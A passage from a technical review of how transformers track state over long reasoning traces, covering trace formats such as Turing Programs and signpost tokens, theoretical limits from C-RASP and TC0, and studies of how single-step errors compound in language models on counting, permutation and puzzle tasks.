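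Citing earlier work, Kraus and colleagues take the view that transformers have no solution to this problem that generalizes to all lengths. Their trace format, described below, removes the need to find the latest entry.

### Turing Programs

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, built a trace format entirely on copying. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads and changes one symbol at a time, so each version of the tape is a copy of the previous one with a small change. In a *Turing Program*, the model writes out each version in turn. Here is their trace for 4324 + 139:

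| Line of the trace | Calculation |
|---|---|
| 4324+139 | none, this is the question |
| 432e+13j(1,3) | 4 + 9 = 13, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| 43c+1d(0,63) | 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, with no carry |
| 4d+b(0,463) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| e+^(0,4463) | 4 + nothing = 4 |
| 4463 | none, this is the answer |

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the digits the model is adding. The next line drops them. The brackets hold the carry and the answer so far, and ^ means a number has run out of digits.

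The position encoding, Hard-ALiBi, comes from *Repeat After Me*. It limits some attention heads to the nearest few tokens and lets the others attend to the whole text without position information. For addition, 6 of the 16 heads in each layer were limited to windows of between one and six tokens. The limited heads can recognize a short piece of text, and the others can find the same piece in the previous line.

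Hou and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on texts of 500 tokens. In the tests, a program gave the model only about the latest 500 tokens, so the model never had to read a longer text than in training. A trace for two 100-digit numbers has roughly 16,000 tokens, but the line the model is writing and the one before it take up only about 400. The question is soon cut off, but the model doesn't need it because every line carries the remaining digits.

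| Task | Largest training size | Test size | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | 50 digits | 100 digits | 98% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Multiplying by a three-digit number | 50 digits | 100 digits | 97% |
| Gradient descent | 50 data points | 80 data points | 95% |

In the gradient descent task, the model fits two coefficients to a list of data points, adjusting them after each point. It writes numbers between −1 and 1 in steps of about 0.01, and Hou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within two steps of the right one. On the arithmetic tasks, answers had to match exactly. Results on long additions varied considerably between training runs. Other researchers had already extended addition from 40 to 100 digits, but they used column labels, reversed digits and position encodings chosen for that task. Turing Programs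 are more general because any algorithm can run on a Turing machine.

The evidence for that generality is weaker. Hou and colleagues generated ten random Turing machines, each with 5 internal states and 15 symbols, and trained a model on each to write the next version of the tape. The models were still almost perfect on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. But the models only had to carry out one step, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that errors could build up over many steps.

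They also proved that a short program in RASP, a language for describing transformer computations, can run a Turing machine for a number of steps exponential in n. The program copies by matching sequences of n tokens, so the proof requires that no such sequence occurs twice in the input or on any later tape. This excludes many computations, including most that work on long runs of one symbol. The experiments hardly tested this restriction, since random digits seldom repeat a long sequence. Hard-ALiBi does not remove the restriction, because Guo and colleagues' proof about runs covers versions of Hard-ALiBi with limited views.

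### A limit on traces built from counts

Kraus and colleagues asked which traces a transformer could learn on short instances and then continue correctly at any length. They used the counting language C-RASP, in which information moves between positions only through counts. At each position, a program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add and compare these counts, and combine the results with "and", "or" and "not". For example, it can decide whether most bits are 1 by comparing the number of 1s with the number of 0s. A transformer computes such counts by attending equally to all earlier tokens. An extended version of C-RASP can also look a fixed number of tokens back.

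*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) guarantees that transformers generalize on any task with a C-RASP program, assuming an idealized learner. The learner sees every instance up to some length and chooses a simple transformer. If that length is large enough, the chosen transformer is correct at all lengths.

Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program can write the trace for a yes-or-no problem, the problem lies in TC0, the upper limit for a single pass. The result holds however long the trace is. The argument has three steps:

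1. The trace depends on the question only through a fixed number of counts. With three counts and a question of 1,000 tokens, each count lies between 0 and 1,000, so there are about a billion possible combinations. This number grows only polynomially with the length of the question.
2. Once the counts are fixed, so are the whole trace and the answer.
3. A shallow circuit can therefore compute the counts and look up the answer in a stored table, without running the trace.

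For parity, the table needs one entry for each possible number of 1s. For rearrangements of five objects, counts are not enough because the order matters.

The same reasoning shows why copying is a barrier. There are 2^n strings of n bits but only polynomially many combinations of counts, so some two different strings must have the same counts, and the program would write the same copy for both.

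This does not contradict the proofs that transformers with long enough traces can solve every problem in P, because those proofs use hand-chosen weights. The idealized learner must find one rule that works at every length, and it can only choose among networks whose attention works the same way throughout the text. Suitable weights may exist for every length even if the learner never finds one rule for all of them.

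The proof applies to transformers with absolute position encodings or none, and Kraus and colleagues expect it to extend to rotary encoding and ALiBi. For a problem outside TC0, they show only that generalization fails for some rate at which the test length grows with the training length, so a model might still solve instances twice as long as those in training.

### Signposts and records of changes

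The proof assumes a fixed vocabulary. Kraus and colleagues showed that the limit disappears if the vocabulary can grow and the trace uses it in the right way. Their format has two parts, one for each barrier.

*Signpost tokens* are labels that occur only once in the question. The string 1101 becomes 1 c1 1 c2 0 c3 1 c4, where each c is a single token. To refer to the third bit, the trace repeats c3, which attention can match to its only occurrence in the question, however many 0s the string contains. The letters that Zhou and colleagues placed before digits and bits had the same purpose. Short training examples would never reach the higher labels if counting always began at c1, so Kraus and colleagues started the labels at a random point in each example. A string of four bits might use c41 to c44.

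A *value-change record* gives both the old and the new value. Take five boxes, with a book in A, a cat in B, a hat in C, a dog in D and an apple in E. The trace records three swaps as follows:

| Swap | Changes recorded |
|---|---|
| E and A | E: apple → book; A: book → apple |
| A and B | A: apple → cat; B: cat → apple |
| E and C | E: book → hat; C: hat → book |

To find what is in A, the model counts how often each object entered and left it, with the starting object as one entry:

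| Object | Times into A | Times out of A |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 1 | 1 |
| Apple | 1 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |

Only the cat has entered A more often than it has left, so A contains the cat. The order of the records does not matter, so the model never has to work out which is the latest. This would not work if the records gave only new values, because if "apple" and "cat" each occurred once for A, the counts would be the same whichever came last.

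Kraus and colleagues used this format to simulate any Turing machine. Each step is written as four tokens: the machine's internal state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the change to the cell. The trace never copies the whole tape, so its length grows in proportion to the number of steps. They proved that an idealized learner can learn such traces from short instances and continue them at any length.

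A real model has a limited vocabulary, but it doesn't need unlimited signposts because it can read only a limited amount of text. Kraus and colleagues note that a model that reads at most N tokens needs only N/2 signposts, since each signpost labels another token.

### Tests of the new formats

On the swap task, models were trained on lengths up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. With records of value changes, they got past 1.7 times the training length, the furthest they had reached with labels alone. Labels also clearly helped models evaluate logical formulas such as (NOT true) AND false.

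In the formula task, the labels number each part of the formula in order of evaluation, and each operator's label also lists the numbers of the parts it takes as input. For the formula above, "true" is 0, NOT is 1 and refers to 0, "false" is 2, and AND is 3 and refers to 1 and 2. The trace then reads 0 true, 1 false, 2 false, 3 false. Because the labels already give the structure of the formula, some of the gain may come from that and not from easier lookups.

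Kraus and colleagues tested which errors each part of the format prevents, using a version of the swap task with only two kinds of object, in which values repeat often. Models without labels frequently copied the wrong boxes or the wrong instruction. Labels greatly reduced these errors, but in longer tests the models still wrote the wrong contents after correctly naming the swap. Errors of this kind stayed rare in models that used value-change records. These results fit the idea that copying and finding the latest value are separate obstacles.

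The results were less reliable for swaps than for parity. When Kraus and colleagues raised the training length to 50, only one run with both labels and value-change records generalized, and they suspect that these models needed more training. They also picked the three best runs using validation examples that included lengths beyond the training range. The curves therefore show what these formats can achieve when longer, correctly labelled instances are available for selecting a model.

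They also tried both ideas, without further training, on three existing language models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters), Mistral Small (24 billion) and Llama 3.3 (70 billion). These models are now several generations old. Each prompt contained five worked examples, with ordinary numbers as labels. Labels generally improved accuracy on formulas and swaps, especially on longer instances. Without labels, the models sometimes did worse than guessing because they stopped following the instructions.

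For value changes, the models had to read a short program that assigned numbers to variables and give the final values without writing a trace. All three did much better when comments in the program listed each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". But no variable in the sample program changes more than once, so a model could read a variable's latest value from its comment without counting changes.

### Counters, variable names and self-training

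Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, had already shown that a trace can compute by counting alone. To test whether 1101 has an even number of 1s, their program starts from the number of 1s and repeatedly writes a token that means "subtract 2". The current value is the number of 1s minus twice the number of these tokens. In this example, the value goes from 3 to 1 to −1 and never equals 0, so the number of 1s is odd. The model can recompute the value from the counts at any time, so it never copies the value or looks it up.

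Jiang and colleagues proved that such traces can carry out any computation on an input consisting of a single repeated letter, such as testing whether its length is prime. This is consistent with the TC0 limit because there is only one such input of each length, and TC0 allows a separate circuit for each length, so each circuit can have the right answer built in.

When the order of the input matters, C-RASP traces cannot even recognize all palindromes. Jiang and colleagues solved this with a position encoding based on the binary digits of each position. The trace adds filler tokens until the length of the text, written in binary, encodes the input. In principle this allows any computation, but for an input of 20 letters the text would need more than two million tokens.

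They trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, including primes and multiplication, with inputs of up to 100 symbols. On inputs of 201 to 300 symbols, accuracy was at least 99.7% when the numbers were written as runs of one letter. For binary numbers, accuracy was 100% with the special encoding and 0% without it. Kraus and colleagues point out that nobody has yet trained a language model with this encoding, whereas their own format works with standard ones.

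*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* uses variable names instead of signposts. Every clause defines a new variable, so this proof also needs a vocabulary that grows with the length of the instance. Unlike the guarantees based on C-RASP, the proof analyzes gradient descent itself, although for a simplified one-layer network that learns the step before it learns where to attend.

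For rearrangements, attention to irrelevant clauses limits how far the model generalizes, but the proof shows that the model can still handle instances twice as long as those in training. It can therefore label these longer instances itself, train on its own answers and then double the length again. Repeating this reaches the longest instance for which there are enough variable names, and no one has to supply correct traces for the longer instances.

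### What the idealized learner assumes

The learner behind the C-RASP guarantees always finds a simple solution and is given far more data than real training provides. It would correctly handle all of the about 2.1 billion bit strings of length 30 or less, while Kraus and colleagues trained their parity models on 2 million examples.

The guarantee also does not specify how long the training instances must be. According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for C-RASP programs in general. The paper's example is computing the parity of strings with at most k 1s. A C-RASP program exists for every k, so the theory predicts that transformers will eventually generalize, but in experiments they fail even at moderate values such as k = 50.

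Zetzsche and colleagues explain the gap by how much data the learner may need. For restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that a number of examples exponential in the size of the program is enough. The program for this parity task grows polynomially with k, so the bound is exponential in k. A much shorter program can decide whether a string contains more than k 1s, so the bound for that task is polynomial in k. Consistent with these bounds, trained transformers generalized much better on that task than on parity.

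C-RASP can also underestimate transformers, because it cannot express attention that depends on how well two tokens match. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on a task that requires a chain of such lookups. C-RASP classes this task as hard, but the transformers generalized to longer inputs. C-RASP is therefore a less reliable guide to what attention can look up. The result casts less doubt on the TC0 limit, because Kraus and colleagues also proved it for limit transformers. These are the mathematical model that underlies the idealized learner, and they can express everything in C-RASP.

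## How large language models lose track of the state

Large pretrained language models usually write traces in their own words, not in a format designed for copying or lookup. They also read instructions, tool results and other text between steps. They can fail condition 4 in three ways, which a list of five numbers illustrates. The list starts as 3 1 4 2 5, and the model has to swap the numbers in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4:

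| Trace | After swap 1 | After swap 2 | After swap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 4 2 3 5 |
| State never written | "done" | "done" | a guess at the final list |
| State written but misread | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 | 1 3 2 4 5 |
| State overwritten by a wrong copy | 1 3 4 2 5 | 1 4 2 3 5 | 1 4 3 2 5 |

If the trace never writes out the list, the model has to combine all the swaps in a single pass. For long series, this is the rearrangement problem that probably lies outside TC0. In the misread trace, the model applies the last swap to the first list instead of the second. In the bottom row, the model gets the second swap wrong, then performs the third correctly but on the wrong list. That row comes from a real trace in *The Deterministic Horizon* by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026).

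One error can lead to another, because the model uses a result based on a misreading as the state for its next step. Readers can't always tell from a wrong list whether the model misread the old list or made a mistake writing the new one.

### A counter that inserted text can break

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on a 400-step ledger task. Each message contained a record with a short code, two numbers and a random token. The model had to reply with one line: the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If the code had already appeared, the model had to report a duplicate instead. It answered without a separate reasoning trace, and its replies, right or wrong, stayed in the text it read.

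The count is the state, and the model only has to read it from its last reply and add 1. It made no counting errors in 20 runs on each of two machines, a total of 8,000 steps per machine. Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. The count went wrong in every run on both machines, and on one machine 5,072 of the 8,000 replies had a wrong count.

The local work, copying the code and adding the two numbers, hardly changed. On the same machine the error rate was 0.77% without the block and 0.58% with it, a difference that could be chance. The results from the other machine do not rule out an increase of up to about 60%, but that is still far less than the effect on the count. The block appeared only in the current message, so at step 100 it made the whole text just 14% longer.

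Relevant text harmed the count at least as much as irrelevant text. When Serval listed the codes seen so far before each record, errors in spotting duplicates fell to about a quarter, but the count again failed in all 20 runs. The first counting error came at a median of step 18, compared with step 114 for the irrelevant block. A list of made-up codes in the same layout did similar harm, so the relevance of the text may not matter much.

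To test what the count depends on, Serval edited one of the model's replies at around step 100 to make the count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong count, although the earlier correct counts were still in the text. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

A last experiment combined the irrelevant block with different reminders over 200 steps:

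| Text before each record | Runs with a wrong count | Replies with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Block, then the correct count | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Block, then neutral text of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Block, and the correct count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

The single reminder was unreliable. In 5 of the 15 runs that received it, the count was never right again, and in 4 others it stayed right for at least five steps but later went wrong.

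Restating the state at every step therefore worked, and it added only about 16 tokens per message. But the reminders came from a program that already tracked the correct count, and a system with such a program hardly needs the model to count. The study also covers only one very simple kind of state and one family of models with reasoning switched off.

### Permutation puzzles

Guo and colleagues gave twelve models shuffled lists of 8, 12 or 16 numbers to put into a target order by swapping neighbours. The *depth* of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, from 1 to 60. In one condition the models wrote a trace, and in another they could call an exact solver. These are the percentages of puzzles that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, solved:

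| Depth | Written trace | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11 to 20 | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21 to 30 | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31 to 40 | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41 to 50 | 13.9% | 86.7% |
| More than 50 | 6.6% | 82.3% |

The twelve models solved 17% to 42% of puzzles deeper than 20 with a trace, and 76% to 94% with the solver. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, ranged from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to o3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

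Lost state explains only part of this gap, because the models had to choose the swaps as well as carry them out, and the solver did both. Giving the models a tool that applied their chosen swaps and returned the new list would measure the effect of lost state more directly. The deepest puzzles also have longer lists, because eight numbers never need more than 28 neighbour swaps, so the effect of depth is mixed with the effect of list length.

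The failed traces say more about the state. Guo and colleagues sorted 2,847 of them, from these puzzles and seven other tasks, into five types:

| Type of failure | Depth up to 10 | Depth 21 to 30 | Depth over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An element ends up in the wrong place | 42% | 35% | 31% |
| The right operation, carried out wrongly | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| Stopping before the target | 18% | 21% | 23% |
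| Going back to earlier states | 5% | 12% | 14% |
| Writing an impossible state | 4% | 6% | 8% |

In the first two types of failure, which make up over half of the failures at every depth, the model mostly overwrites the state with a wrong copy. A larger share of traces loop on deeper puzzles. In one looping trace, the model alternated between the same two lists from step 15 onwards.

These shares are approximate at best. Adding back the 33 traces that Guo and colleagues excluded gives exactly 30 traces for each of 96 model-task pairs, yet they report results on the three real-world tasks for only four of the twelve models.

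The models already wrote out the full list after each swap in these puzzles. Restating the state prevents the first fault, but the model can make the third each time it copies the list. Extra training helped little. Guo and colleagues trained the small Llama model on 5,000 shortest solutions with every intermediate list written out, and accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points on puzzles of depth up to 10 but by only 0.9 on those deeper than 20. They attribute this to a limit of the transformer architecture, but results from one small model and 5,000 examples are weak evidence for such a general claim.

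Other studies found that newer models also lose track of the state, including in more practical tasks. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle. The failures included contradictory intermediate states. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs in which GPT-5 and Claude models used websites, databases and other software environments. As tasks got longer, failures of planning and memory, such as forgetting an earlier constraint, became the dominant kinds of failure.

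### A state carried through 196 calls

An open model has kept an exact state for much longer than results on the puzzles would suggest. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, compute MD5, a function that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. The calculation takes 64 rounds and has a state of four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to pass the right numbers to each of 196 successive calls. After every round it also had to update the state so that the old d became a, the old b became c, the old c became d, and the newly computed number became b.

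On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of these were correct to the last bit. Another 71 runs there produced none, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted. On a second service, only two runs finished, both with wrong results. Even so, the 21 correct runs show that a transformer can carry an exact state through nearly 200 steps when the procedure is fixed and the model doesn't have to plan.

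The most common new error was again a copying error, in which the model moved the four numbers along incorrectly. Seven long runs also jumped from round 39 to round 48, and none of them succeeded.

Success fell sharply when the model could no longer read its earlier reasoning. Some hosting services delete that reasoning between calls, so any state the model worked out there is missing at the next step. Moving the same text into the visible part of the reply didn't help, perhaps because the model had learned to look for its working only in the reasoning part. Runs with the text moved usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls.

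Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with copies of the same model and took the majority of three answers for each calculation. Voting removed most of the arithmetic errors but could not fix errors in the state, since a correct calculation on the wrong numbers still gives a wrong result.

### Passing on only part of the trace

Long traces contain many outdated states, so some methods delete most of the text during reasoning. In *The Markovian Thinker*, a model reasons in chunks of up to 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, a program clears the text and starts a new chunk with the question, about a hundred tokens from the start of the trace and the last 4,000 tokens of the old chunk. Training rewards only correct final answers, so the model has to learn to put the information needed to continue near the end of each chunk.

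A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained this way to use up to 24,000 tokens, did at least as well on competition mathematics as one that kept its whole trace. Deleting text also saves computation, because attention otherwise compares every new token with all earlier ones. The researchers estimate training would take 7 months on a single H100 GPU for traces averaging 96,000 tokens, compared with 27 with full traces. For traces below about 32,000 tokens, chunking can be slower, since the model processes the carried-over text twice.

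The method works as long as the state fits into the text carried over from one chunk to the next. With 2,000-token chunks, which carry over only 1,000 tokens, accuracy stayed lower throughout training. The researchers also tried crosswords, where the state includes every word found so far. If a word isn't carried over, the model has to find it again or do without it. Two larger models with no training in this method did about as well as with full traces on 7×7 grids but worse on 14×14 grids.

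A model can also write an explicit summary and control when it does so. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate such summaries, then rewarded whole series of rounds for a correct final answer. This rewards the early summaries too, which matters because a poor one can ruin the reasoning that follows. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose by 21%, and on the 2025 contest the model took about a third less time than with an ordinary long trace.

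In *PENCIL*, Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025) had a program delete a model's finished work and keep only the answer, as recursive models do. Unlike recursive models, this one could still read the surrounding text while it worked. They trained a transformer with 25 million parameters from scratch on a puzzle about five houses, in which clues about colours, nationalities and pets determine who owns the fish. It solved 97% of the puzzles, while a model trained on ordinary traces solved 25%. Both models could read only 2,048 tokens, and an ordinary trace could reach 151,000, so the result shows the value of deletion when space is very short.

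Yang and colleagues also define when a short state can safely replace a longer text. The model must write the same next token after either one, however the text continues. For parity, the state must therefore include the position as well as the parity so far. If two texts need different continuations but are replaced by the same state, the model will continue at least one of them incorrectly, unless it can recover the difference from the question.

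A programmer can check this condition in advance for calculations like parity, but not for open-ended reasoning. Deleting the earlier work also prevents the model from checking it for mistakes.

### Memory and code outside the text

An external memory lets a program clear the text without losing the results. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, added commands to PENCIL for storing a value under a label and reading it back. One of their tests is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Different choices often leave the same items to consider and the same remaining weight, so a model without external memory solves the same subproblem repeatedly.

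In one comparison, small models were trained on identical traces. At test time, some could read values from memory, while others had to predict them. With ten items, the models that could read from memory solved 91.8% of the problems, and the others solved 63.8%.

Memory can cause problems. On a shortest-path task in which storing results saved no work, reading and writing made the models about three times slower. A model can also try to read an entry that doesn't exist. When the program did nothing about these faulty reads, the smallest model solved 28% of six-item problems, compared with 58% without any memory. Cancelling the reads and letting the model compute the value raised the 28% to 68%. If a model stores a wrong value, memory preserves the error.

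Code can update the state as well as store it. This removes the model's copying errors from the steps, but someone has to express the problem in a form the code can handle, which is easy for number lists and hard for a legal argument. The model also still has to pass the problem to the code and copy the result back. In the permutation puzzles, the solver made no mistakes, but the models failed on 6% to 24% of the deeper puzzles because of errors in formatting, parsing or transcription.

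## How errors in single steps add up

A model that almost always reads and copies its state correctly will still eventually make a mistake. Condition 5 requires the error per step to be small relative to the number of steps, k. If errors follow a simple pattern, a short formula shows how small the error per step must be.

### From step accuracy to horizon length

Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. Two correct steps in a row have probability p × p, and k correct steps have probability p^k. The *horizon length* is the number of steps a model completes without error with a given probability, usually one half. Setting p^k to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives:

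k = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

When errors are rare, this is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a tenfold cut in errors makes the horizon ten times as long. A stricter standard, such as 80% instead of 50%, shortens it to about a third:

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

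The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same reasoning to argue that models that write one token at a time are "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. In a post quoted in the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he wrote that training can reduce e but cannot eliminate the problem.

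Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% improves single-step accuracy by less than one percentage point but extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693. The two conclusions are compatible because, although no model with a fixed error rate can continue forever without a mistake, each instance has a finite number of steps, and a low enough error rate extends the horizon beyond that number.

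### When the assumptions fail

Other replies to LeCun question his assumptions. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that a few tokens account for most of the risk of error. They cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, and they expect the error rate of the rest to approach zero. If 1,000 tokens each have a 1% error rate, the whole text is correct 0.004% of the time. If only 50 of them have that error rate and the rest have none, the figure is about 61%. They have not fitted this model to data, and it offers little help with repeated steps, because every token in a parity trace is a new state and the number of risky tokens therefore grows in proportion to k.

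Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, questions whether errors are permanent. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps, but once off track has a 50% chance of recovering at each step. It will be on track about 98% of the time, however long it continues. But a wrong running total doesn't correct itself, so this kind of recovery requires a way to detect the error.

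Errors can also grow. *Limited Reasoning Space* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which every deviation from the correct state is multiplied by a constant factor at each step. Cutting noise tenfold then adds a roughly fixed number of steps to the horizon instead of making it ten times as long. This model fits a drifting internal state better than a state written in digits, because digits have no in-between values, as Nye and colleagues pointed out.

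### A running sum with the plan supplied

To measure how long models can keep repeating an easy step, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running sum. If apple is 12, chair is −40 and river is 75, the correct replies to these three words are 12, −28 and 47.

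Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, had to answer without writing any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still error-free by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, the error-free share would have taken 69 turns to fall to half. A fall to half in 15 turns corresponds to an average step accuracy of only about 95.5%.

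Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones before going wrong, although they were barely more accurate on the first step. A benchmark of single steps would therefore not have shown most of the difference.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous sum, even when that sum was wrong, so one wrong sum did not automatically make the later turns count as errors.

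### How past mistakes cause new ones

The decline could have come from the growing length of the text or from the model's own mistakes building up in it. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones they wrote themselves, controlling the share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so some of the decline came from length alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors planted in the history rose. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but planted errors lowered their accuracy too.

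Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. In Serval's ledger task, a model given a wrong count carried the error forward but kept adding 1 correctly. With self-conditioning, earlier errors also made new ones more frequent.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers rather than likely continuations. Their reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers, and their input left out the reasoning from earlier turns. Prompting ordinary models to write out their steps did not have the same benefit.

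Limiting an ordinary model's context to its most recent turns also helped, because the context then contained fewer of the model's mistakes but still included the last total.

Something similar may happen in practical tasks. Sinha and colleagues reviewed annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, involved a model repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. They warn that judging whether a step in such a task was correct is often subjective.

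### How many additions fit into one reply

In another experiment, the model received many words at once and had to return only their final sum. The researchers searched for the largest number of words at which at least 80% of the answers were correct. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not manage more than six. Reasoning models managed far more:

| Model | Additions in one reply |
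|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If the simple formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error per 10,000 additions and a horizon of over 6,700 at the usual 50% standard. The formula may well not hold, so these figures only give a sense of scale.

Adding a list of numbers is also in TC0, so in principle a network could do it in parallel in a single pass. The test therefore does not show that these models needed 2,176 sequential operations. The experiment with one word per turn avoids this weakness because the model must output each sum before it receives the next word.

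Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the single-reply test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which they regard as too sequential for TC0 in general. Without written reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices. With it, models could again handle much longer chains. The failure on two matrices is weak evidence about sequential depth, though, because a single product already takes several lookups, multiplications and additions.

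### Newer models on longer tasks

More recent benchmarks test larger units of work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) divides command-line tasks into segments. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 74%. Over six segments, these rates fell to 47% and 16%.

The calculation illustrates how a modest gap compounds, but it doesn't test whether errors are independent. The average is a geometric mean, the sixth root of the share of runs that passed all six segments, so it would be the same if models failed mostly at one hard segment.

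*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. The model's score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The software around a model can therefore matter as much as the model's own error rate.

Both benchmarks require models to choose steps as well as carry them out, so they don't isolate step accuracy as the running sum does. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, still lists as an open question whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale.

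### The dispute over puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, started a long argument about what such failures mean. It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

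On every puzzle, the models did well on small instances, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on larger ones. Near the size where accuracy collapsed, they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the full solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models could not reason in a way that generalizes to harder problems.

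Sinha and colleagues reply that the models must have known the plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves, and that they failed at carrying it out. Because each extra disk doubles the number of moves, a small error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven and 8% with eight.

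Critics also blamed the limit on how much a model can write, since long solutions might not fit. In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that accuracy had already collapsed at seven or eight disks, where solutions fit well within the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. They nevertheless removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

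Another objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that holds three people. The revised version notes that these cases need a boat that holds four, and leaves them out. It adds that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

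Critics also reported that the same models could write a short program that solved the Tower of Hanoi, which suggests that the models had learned the procedure. Shojaee and colleagues respond that they wanted to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. This is the relevant ability for the argument about repeated steps.

The objections weaken the claim about reasoning, but the simple error formula doesn't explain all the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on the 31 moves for five disks. It got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If accuracy per step were constant, the first error should come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. River Crossing is a poor example of repeating an easy step, because the solver has to search for a safe sequence. Compounding errors also don't explain why models wrote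 less on harder puzzles.

Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely token. With some randomness, it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

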